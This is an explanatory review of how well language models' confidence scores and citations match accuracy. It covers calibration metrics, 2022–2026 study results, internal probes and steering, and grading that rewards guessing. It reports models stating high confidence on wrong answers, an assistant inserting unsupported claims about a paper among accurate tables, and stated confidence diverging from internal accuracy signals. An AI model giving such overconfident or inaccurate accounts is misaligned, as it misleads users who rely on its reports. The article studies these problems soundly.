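# Confidence scores and source annotations on AI-generated claims: are they accurate, and do people and AI agents use them?

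## What are confidence scores and source annotations, and how is calibration measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce true and false statements in the same fluent prose. To help readers tell them apart, developers and researchers add annotations to the text. A confidence score is a number meant to give the probability that an answer or claim is correct. A source annotation names the document a claim is based on. A fuller form, called source lineage or provenance, also records which steps and AI systems changed the claim. Calibration is how closely confidence scores match accuracy. If scores are well calibrated, 80% of the claims with a score of 80% are correct.

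Suppose a chatbot writes that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out, and adds "confidence: 85%" and a link to Wikipedia's article on Harrison. The score means that about 85 in 100 of the claims this chatbot marks 85% should be true. It means little for the Harrison claim alone, since he either was 25 or was not. The link means that a reader who opens the article should find a passage that states or implies the claim. The article gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, which together imply that he was 25. The link doesn't show whether Wikipedia has those dates right.

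### From the estimate to the decision

A confidence score improves a decision only if several steps all succeed. The model has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong and express that estimate accurately in a number or phrase. The software around the model has to attach the score to the right claim and pass it unchanged to a person or a downstream agent (an AI system that takes another system's output as its input). That person or agent then has to act on the score by checking doubtful claims and relying on solid ones.

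Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small open models from the Qwen2.5 family to state their confidence from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. They also put the same questions to the models under a scheme that gave one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing. Under that scheme, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should never pass. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. At least one of the two formats therefore expressed the models' estimates badly, whatever those estimates were.

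Google's programming interface for its Gemini models has a field for a confidence score next to each citation. According to Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata* reference page, that field is empty for Gemini 2.5 and later, and developers should ignore it.

### Three ways to obtain a score

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model to write one in its answer, such as "85%". This is called verbalized confidence, and it works with any model that answers in text. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that it needs only a single generation and no access to the model's internals. Its weakness is that wording the request differently can change the number.

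Token probability comes from the machinery of text generation. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token given everything before it. If the $T$ tokens of an answer have the probabilities $q_1, q_2, \dots, q_T$, the probability of the whole answer is their product:

$$P(\text{answer}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T.$$

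The product of token probabilities tends to shrink as an answer gets longer, so researchers often take its $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a product of 0.36 and a length-normalized score of about 0.71. Neither figure is obviously the right measure of confidence in the answer. A deeper problem is that these probabilities depend on wording as well as facts. If a model always names Paris as the capital of France but sometimes writes "Paris" and sometimes "It's Paris", each phrasing will have a lower probability than the two combined.

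The other problem is that many users of closed models cannot use this method because they cannot get token probabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google's Gemini did at version 2.5 Pro but no longer did at 3.1 Pro. Several of OpenAI's GPT models, up to GPT-5.4, still returned them, although *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adds that OpenAI has withdrawn token probabilities from its reasoning endpoints.

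The remaining way is to ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the generation, and measure how often the answers agree. Seven matching answers out of ten give a score of 0.7. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, refine this by grouping answers that share a meaning (two answers belong together if each implies the other) and computing the entropy, a measure of spread, over the groups. Low semantic entropy indicates that the answers mostly share one meaning, even if their wording differs, and high semantic entropy indicates that their meanings vary. Measuring agreement requires several generations per question, ten in most of the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, and it cannot catch an error that the model repeats every time, such as a popular misconception learned in training.

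The three methods do not give similar numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated verbalized confidence, or the reverse. They also point out that users and downstream agents see only the generated text, so good token probabilities don't help them unless someone passes the numbers on. Researchers have not settled which method is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists one earlier study that favored verbalized scores, another that favored token probabilities for less common questions, and a third that favored agreement among samples. It then shows that the best method can depend on how researchers set up the comparison, even when the answers stay the same.

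### Calibration, ECE, the Brier score and discrimination

Every measure below needs two inputs per answer: a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$ that the model uses,

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

No finite test can check this at every value, so the usual practice is to sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and compare averages. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin $B_m$:

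$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The best possible expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The result varies with the choice of bins, sometimes by a lot. Ghosh and colleagues also tested a probe, a small classifier that estimates confidence from a model's internal activations. On the same answers, its ECE was 0.034 with ten bins and 0.050 with fifteen.

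The Brier score avoids bins and takes the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which has a plain reading in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026). Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. In symbols,

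$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}),$$

where $p^{+}$ is the confidence of a random correct answer, $p^{-}$ that of a random wrong one, and a tie counts as half a win. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order matters, so adding 0.1 to every score leaves AUROC where it was.

### Ten answers, three models

Suppose three models answer the same ten questions, and each gets the same six right. They differ only in the confidence they attach.

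| | Confidence on the 6 right answers | Confidence on the 4 wrong answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Model C | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.015 | 1 |

All ten of Model A's answers fall in one bin, with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so its ECE is 0.30. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33, and nearly all of that comes from the four confident mistakes. Model B's answers also fall in one bin, but its confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24.

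Model C's answers fall into two bins. The six right answers have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 1, and the four wrong ones have confidence 0.15 and accuracy 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. Model C is worse than Model B by this measure, but its Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.15²) / 10 = 0.015, and it is more useful to someone who has to use the answers. A user who accepts every answer scored above 0.5 and checks the rest by hand will catch all four errors. With Model B's scores, the user can only accept all ten answers or check all ten, the same choice they would have with no scores.

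The Brier score gets the order right because it contains both properties. A standard decomposition, which Ghosh and colleagues apply to language models, splits it into

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is squared calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is how far accuracy in the bins differs from overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers. For these ten questions, uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model A has reliability 0.09 and resolution zero. Model B has zero for both. Model C has reliability 0.015 and resolution 0.24, the maximum possible for these questions.

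Poor calibration is easier to fix than scores that fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Given enough graded answers, a developer can subtract 0.3 from each of Model A's scores to match Model B's, or stretch Model C's scores to 1 and 0 to bring its ECE to zero. No such adjustment can make Model B match Model C, because Model B's scores don't indicate which answers are wrong.

Real systems show a milder version of this pattern. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every kind of score, verbalized confidence had the best ECE (0.037 with fifteen bins) but the worst Brier score (0.171). Agreement among ten samples had the worst ECE (0.070) but the best Brier score (0.147), with about twice the resolution of verbalized confidence. The models were right on only 28% of the questions, and verbalized confidence, once adjusted for calibration, mostly stayed close to that rate,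 much as Model B does. ECE can mislead in this way at any model size, but the largest model tested had only 7 billion parameters, so the gaps may be larger or smaller for leading models.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, find that published AUROC values, which measure discrimination, are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and withheld its least confident answers until the error rate fell to 5%. This withheld 52% of the correct answers at an AUROC of 0.71 and about 28% at 0.85. The loss fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or above.

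Yona and colleagues conclude from this that evaluations should prioritize discrimination over calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense lean the other way and call AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores whether the numbers are meaningful. Both positions are reasonable, and the difference depends mostly on who uses the score. An engineer with a few thousand graded answers needs discrimination, but can find a good cutoff on any scale. A reader who sees one claim marked 85% can't correct the scale, so that reader needs calibration too. Reporting ECE, the Brier score, AUROC and accuracy together is safest. Accuracy is needed because easy questions improve the Brier score. A model that is right 95% of the time and always gives 0.95 gets a Brier score of 0.0475, which is low and therefore good, with no discrimination.

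Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none.

### True, or supported by the source

A score next to a citation may indicate whether the source supports the claim, rather than whether the claim is true. Google Cloud, for example, defines the score in its citation field as confidence "that the reference supports the claim", so a score of 0.95 there does not mean the claim is 95% likely to be true.

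Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give a test for support in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, the source of the Harrison example. A source passage P supports a claim s if a typical listener would agree that "According to P, s". The claim must first make sense on its own. For example, "he was 25 years old" can't be tested until someone specifies who he was and at what moment. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether the claim is true, and they leave the quality of the source to other measures.

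Whether a claim is true is separate from whether its cited source supports it. If the Wikipedia article misprinted Harrison's birth year as 1942, it would fully support the false claim that he was 26. A true claim can also have a useless citation. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a statement that Berlin is the capital of Germany, which cites a document about Berlin's nightlife.

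The probability that a source supports a claim can be well above the probability that the claim is true. If there is a 95% chance that a source supports a claim, and the source is right 80% of the time when it does, the chance that the claim is both supported and true is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Even if every unsupported claim were true, the total chance of truth would be only 0.81. To estimate whether a claim is true, a reader also needs to know how reliable the source is, which neither the citation nor its score provides.

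Source lineage adds a further condition, that the cited document helped produce the claim. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if it meets this condition and the document supports the claim. A model may instead answer from what it learned in training and then look for a document that agrees. The claim can then be true and supported by the document, but the citation is wrong about where the claim came from. Readers can't detect this by opening the document, because the answer and the citation look the same either way.

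## How closely do models' stated confidence figures match their accuracy?

In most tests published in 2026, language models state more confidence than their accuracy supports. The gap ranges from almost nothing to nearly 60 percentage points, and the choice of questions can affect it more than the choice of model. Even so, answers stated with higher confidence are usually more likely to be right.

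### Early findings, 2022 to 2023

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models of up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the lettered options matched accuracy well, but replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration. For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer, asked it whether the answer was true, and recorded the probability it gave to "True". Those probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples, and less so without them.

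The confidence figures above were all token probabilities. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to write calibrated confidence as text, which they believed nobody had done before. They fine-tuned it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each labeled with GPT-3's success rate on that type of problem. On problems with several valid answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better), compared with 0.34 for a constant guess and 0.37 for token probability. On multiplication and division, stated confidence only matched the constant guess, and token probability beat both.

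Newer models' confidence figures also seemed to be getting closer to their accuracy without special training. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave its answer to a medical exam question a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4 for the finding that post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant, made calibration worse even when accuracy improved. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that having the assistant write down its confidence as a number partly avoided this problem. On trivia questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.078 when confidence was measured by agreement among ten sampled answers, and 0.024 with stated confidence. On TruthfulQA,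 a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, it fell only from 0.445 to 0.350. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered it to 0.198, perhaps because the model had to consider alternatives. Xiong and colleagues (2023), as summarized in *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found that stated confidence was often too high, though calibration tended to improve in more capable models.

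The finding about post-training has not held up as a general rule. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with and without post-training. The post-trained versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC at every size. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three stages of one Mistral model. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained on preferences between pairs of answers was not. Both results can be right because "post-training" covers several procedures.

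### How recent models score

Developers' release reports seldom include calibration figures, so most of the evidence on recent models comes from outside researchers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, split equally among spatial reasoning, precise calculation, single words from well-known books, and practically unknowable facts, such as the color of a particular Madrid kiosk on 1 April 2026. Each model answered the set three times and gave a probability with every answer. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875.

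The table shows five of the models and the one human tester. Its fourth column, calculated from the published accuracies, shows the Brier score each participant would get by giving their overall accuracy as their confidence in every answer.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
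| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Two models had better Brier scores than the one human tested, a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. The margin was only 0.002, less than the variation between runs of a single model, so it's fairer to call the result a tie.

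The tied Brier scores also have different causes. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, and much of its low score came from being right so often. Varying its confidence from question to question improved its score by only 0.040 compared with giving a constant figure. The improvement was 0.079 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.103 for the human, who got more questions wrong but was better at telling which answers were wrong. At the bottom of the table, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored better with a constant figure.

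Five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Newer models did not always do better, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. On the unknowable questions, strong models tended to be underconfident, stating 25% but guessing right more often than that.

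Most tests from autumn 2026, which cover newer models, found overconfidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested eight models on two hard multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated on the first. All eight models were overconfident on the second, MMMU-Pro, whose questions involve images. Sonnet 5's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10.1 points on MMMU-Pro, and the largest gap was 59.6 points.

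Results are similar on tasks that resemble office work, with large differences between models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six leading models answer 41 questions, three times each, from folders of synthetic financial documents. When the folder held only relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more, averaging 98.5, but only 82.9% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on answers it rated 90 or more, with an average confidence of 94.5 and 94.8% right. When irrelevant documents were mixed in, Fable 5's accuracy on answers in that range fell to 88.9%, while its confidence hardly changed.

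Sánchez's grading program probably made the models look more overconfident than they were, because it marked some correct answers wrong for their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". When the folders held irrelevant documents, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more under the original grading, excluding 14 wrong answers with no numeric confidence. A provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%.

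Models are also overconfident when they judge other text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that GPT-6 Sol's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 16 points on average. The model gave 88% of its decisions a confidence of 0.9 or higher. Those decisions included 69% of its errors, so a reader who checked only decisions below 0.9 would miss most of the mistakes.

In a few cases, stated confidence is no guide to accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a narrow task, working out the age of an answer's author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so the number mainly indicated which model had produced it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that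 small assistants, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

### Harder questions make models more overconfident

The difficulty of a test can decide whether a model looks overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released between 2024 and 2025 on six question sets. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. GPT-4o stated 86% confidence on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, but answered 36% correctly. OpenAI's o3 stated 76% confidence on SAT reading questions and answered 98% correctly.

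Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. A simple explanation is that confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder or easier, which produces overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones.

Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. A model receives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Government life tables supply the real probability. On average, models stated 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the real figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92.0%.

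Five of the 11 models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The correlation between their stated confidence and the real probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other six. Their guesses at the age of death were hardly better than the other models', so the difference came almost entirely from their stated confidence. In the extreme case of Claude Haiku 3, overconfidence rose by about one point for each point that the best achievable probability fell, which is what happens when stated confidence does not vary with difficulty. The rise was about a twentieth of a point for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

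Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory. The life tables are public, and an AI judge found clear use of their values in about 71% of the LifeEval answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. It found almost none in answers from two other reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. On answers with no sign of memorized values, those two had ECEs of 0.037 and 0.071. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had an ECE of 0.084, so the advantage remains but can be small.

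It can also disappear on another task. In one of the six sets, the models rated answers that the prompt presented as their own earlier work, and about half of these were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4 gave them an average confidence of 96%. Presenting the answers as the model's own may partly explain this, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that assistants are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

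How well confidence matches accuracy also varies with the subject and the dataset. Tao and colleagues tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. Confidence separated right from wrong answers better in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, history, philosophy and psychology, with AUROC more than 10% higher on average. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in the judges' overconfidence, while the choice of model explained only 15%.

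This makes it hard to find one correction that works for every set of questions. A correction works well on questions like those used to fit it. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss gave 23,391 answers to mathematics problems with an average confidence of 79% and an accuracy of 52%. Its AUROC was 0.72, so its confidence was still useful for ranking answers by how likely they were to be right. The researchers fitted a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy and tested it on other problems from the same set. After the correction, only 14% of the answers still had a confidence of 70% or more, and 91% of those were right. On a set where the model is right 90% of the time, the same curve would probably lower its confidence too much.

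### Is stated confidence better than token probability?

Tao and colleagues' survey of 80 models compared three kinds of confidence score, each from a single generation: a percentage written by the model, a length-normalized token probability, and a second model's rating of how certain the wording sounded, based on hedges such as "probably" and "might". The wording-based score performed best, by roughly 10% on both ECE and AUROC.

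Tian and colleagues had found that confidence stated in numbers was at least as good as confidence stated in words, but the two studies defined "words" differently. Tian and colleagues had models choose from a fixed list of phrases, which the researchers then converted to probabilities. Tao and colleagues had a second model read each response and rate its uncertainty, and they checked these ratings only in a small experiment. The second model often assigned high uncertainty to responses that ignored the instructions. Many of those responses were wrong, which raised the AUROC of small models for a reason unrelated to their hedging.

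Comparisons with token probability have a deeper problem, because the same answer can have very different token probabilities depending on the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, by Hankyeol Kim and Pilsung Kang, measured this effect in five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, 20 combinations in all. The prompt asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then held the guess, the stated probability and the grade fixed, and computed the token probability of the guess in different contexts.

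In one context, the guess followed the bare question. In another, it followed the original prompt, the one under which the model had produced it. Average token probability was 0.149 in the first context and 0.732 in the second, for exactly the same answers. The order of the answers changed as well:

| | AUROC, average of 20 combinations |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 |
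| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.757 |

Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other kind of score when models were given the bare question, but worse when they were given the original prompt. With the bare question, the average gap in AUROC between the two kinds of score was 0.145, and changing the context moved the gap by 0.189. For ECE, the gap was 0.304 and moved by 0.287. On each measure, which score performed better changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. The shift also appeared in four larger models, the biggest with 72 billion parameters.

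Most of the change in AUROC came from the instructions. Adding a request for only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, eliminated the advantage of stated confidence. This is probably because a chat model tends to answer a question without instructions in a full sentence, so a one-word answer has a low probability.

Letting a model reason before it answers creates the opposite problem. As Michael and colleagues point out, once the model has written "therefore the answer should be C", C is bound to get a high probability as the final answer. That probability mostly reflects consistency with the previous sentence.

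A general claim that stated confidence beats token probability, or the reverse, is therefore hard to interpret without the full prompt and the method of computing the token score. Tao and colleagues' result holds for their setup, in which the prompt asked for reasoning and confidence along with the answer. Tian and colleagues' result concerns agreement among samples, so it isn't evidence about token probabilities. Such claims are more reliable for multiple-choice tests. When Kim and Kang had models answer with a single letter, the context changed AUROC by only 0.043 on average and never changed which score was better.

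The choice of measure matters even within one setup. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probability on 554 decisions that GPT-4.1 made from images. Stated confidence had a much lower ECE (0.152 against 0.442), but the two scores were about equally good at separating correct decisions from mistakes (AUROC 0.648 and 0.644). Rescaling the token probabilities with a single fitted number lowered their ECE to 0.157, close to that of stated confidence, which needed no rescaling.

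A model's stated confidence may also depend more on how an answer is written than on whether it is correct. Kim and Kang inserted answers of their choice and had the model write only the probability. On trivia questions, the model gave the standard form of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form. Across all four question sets, it gave a correct answer only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong one.

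### Guessing rates measure something else

Some widely quoted figures measure how often a model answers when it should have declined. One is the "hallucination rate" that the testing firm Artificial Analysis reports for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge.

The guessing rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined, so it doesn't depend on stated confidence. Suppose two models each get 50 of 100 questions right. Model D answers every question and always states 50% confidence. Its guessing rate is 100%, and its ECE is zero. Model E declines 48 questions, gets two wrong and states 60% confidence in every answer it gives. Its guessing rate is 4%, but 96% of its answers are right, so its ECE is 0.36. Model E looks far more reliable by guessing rate, even though it is less well calibrated than Model D.

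The rate also differs from the share of all answers that are wrong, so a model with a higher rate can make fewer errors overall. A model that gets 90% of questions right and guesses on half of the rest makes errors on 5% of all questions, while one that gets 40% right and guesses on 11% of the rest makes errors on 6.6%.

A low guessing rate helps people who take any answer at face value, while calibration matters to people who use the confidence figure to decide what to do with an answer. A model's guessing rate and calibration can differ because whether it declines a question depends on a threshold as well as its confidence estimate, and it may have learned a low threshold. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing even when the guess is unlikely to be right. None of the six models that Sánchez tested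 declined any question, but the test gave no credit for declining.

### Long answers need a score for each claim

Nearly all the figures above come from answers that contain one checkable claim, often just a multiple-choice letter, whereas a typical chatbot reply contains many claims. If a reply makes ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. A single score for the reply could reasonably be 95% or 60%, depending on whether it describes each claim or the whole reply, and neither number would help a reader find any false claims.

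A model can also state true and false claims in the same tone. Sánchez describes an example from writing the audit with Fable 5 as an assistant. The model produced accurate tables from the experiment's files, along with three unsupported statements about the paper's design. One was that the paper had no test of questions requiring many steps, although it did. Sánchez noticed only because the model's account of the design seemed inconsistent, and then checked the documents. One case can't establish an error rate, but a single confidence score for those responses would have covered both the accurate tables and the invented statements.

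*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* called the calibration of long answers an open research area in 2023, and measurements are still limited. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes one approach. A language model splits a response into separate assertions and compares each one with the full text of several other responses to the same question. The more those responses agree with an assertion, the higher the confidence assigned to it, and the researchers can check whether the hedging in the text matches that confidence.

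This tests whether the wording matches the model's consistency. Like any measure of agreement, it misses errors that the model repeats every time, and it gives the model a higher score for stating them firmly. Measuring calibration would also require checking every assertion against the facts.

How a grader splits a reply into claims also affects the result. A reply broken into many trivial claims, such as that Paris is in France, will look accurate and well calibrated even if its two important claims are wrong. Errors within a reply also tend to cluster. If a biography confuses two people with the same name, most of its claims will be wrong, so 50 claims from that reply provide much less evidence about calibration than 50 separate questions would.

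## Why does stated confidence differ from what the model registers internally, and can training fix it?

When a model states 95% confidence in a wrong answer, its internal computations may contain no sign of the error, or they may contain one that did not affect the stated number. Experiments on small open models suggest that the second case is common. Training can bring stated confidence much closer to accuracy, and the model still gets nearly as many answers right. But the improvement is smaller on unfamiliar kinds of questions, and some of it comes from the model learning how often it is right overall rather than which answers are wrong.

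### Internal signals of accuracy

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from these numbers. It multiplies each activation $h_j$ by a fitted weight $w_j$ and adds up the results:

$$\text{prediction} = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \cdots + w_dh_d + b.$$

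If the probe's formula also works on questions researchers didn't use to fit it, the activations contain the relevant information, whether or not the model's answer reflects it. Its weights define a direction in the space of activations, so researchers can compare two probes by the angle between their directions.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted two probes to the model Qwen2.5-7B. The first predicted how often the model would get a question right in repeated attempts. It used activations from the end of a prompt that did not mention confidence, before the model began its answer. The second predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only to rate its chances of being right. On new questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated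 confidence.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For these two probes, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Random directions in so large a space are also nearly perpendicular, so the signal that predicts accuracy and the signal that predicts stated confidence were about as unrelated as two random directions. When ten directions were compared for each signal, the average angles were 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 for random directions.

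Asking for an answer and a confidence score together seemed to widen the gap between stated confidence and what the model registers internally. When the model only rated its chances, the activation directions for high confidence and high accuracy partly agreed, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When the prompt also asked it to solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", which may be misleading because their published prompt asks for the confidence before the solution, and they measured activations before the model had written either. The request to solve the problem is therefore a more likely cause than any written reasoning.

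Activation steering tests whether a direction affects what the model writes, which a probe can't show. It adds a vector to the activations while the model generates text. To build the vector, the researchers asked the model each question with 11 prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence. They subtracted the average activations for confidence ratings below 25% from those for ratings above 75%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Mistral-7B stated 64.7% confidence on average without steering. Adding the vector at three quarters of its standard strength raised the average to 99.0%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23.1%. A vector built from mathematics problems also shifted confidence on trivia and general knowledge, though only slightly in Qwen2.5-7B.

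Finally, they combined the two tools, using the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steering to move the stated confidence toward it. On MATH, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B.

This comparison somewhat favors steering. The researchers fitted the probe to graded answers and recalibrated its output, while the unsteered confidence got no such correction, and recalibration alone can greatly reduce ECE. The figures are also calculated from averages over 50 generations per question, so they can't be compared with an ECE for single answers. A developer with access to the activations could report the probe's estimate without steering. The experiment matters more as evidence that these models had usable information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence did not reflect. Whether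 the same holds for much larger models is unknown.

### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

One reason for the mismatch may be how developers grade models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their account has two parts. First, a model that learns the patterns of its training text will make some errors even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong after this first stage. Second, later training doesn't teach the model to answer "I don't know", because most tests penalize that answer.

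If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a model whose best answer has probability $p$ of being right averages $p$ points by answering and none by abstaining. Guessing therefore never lowers the expected score, and a model that always guesses will rank above one with the same knowledge that abstains when uncertain.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, answering is worthwhile only when

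$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

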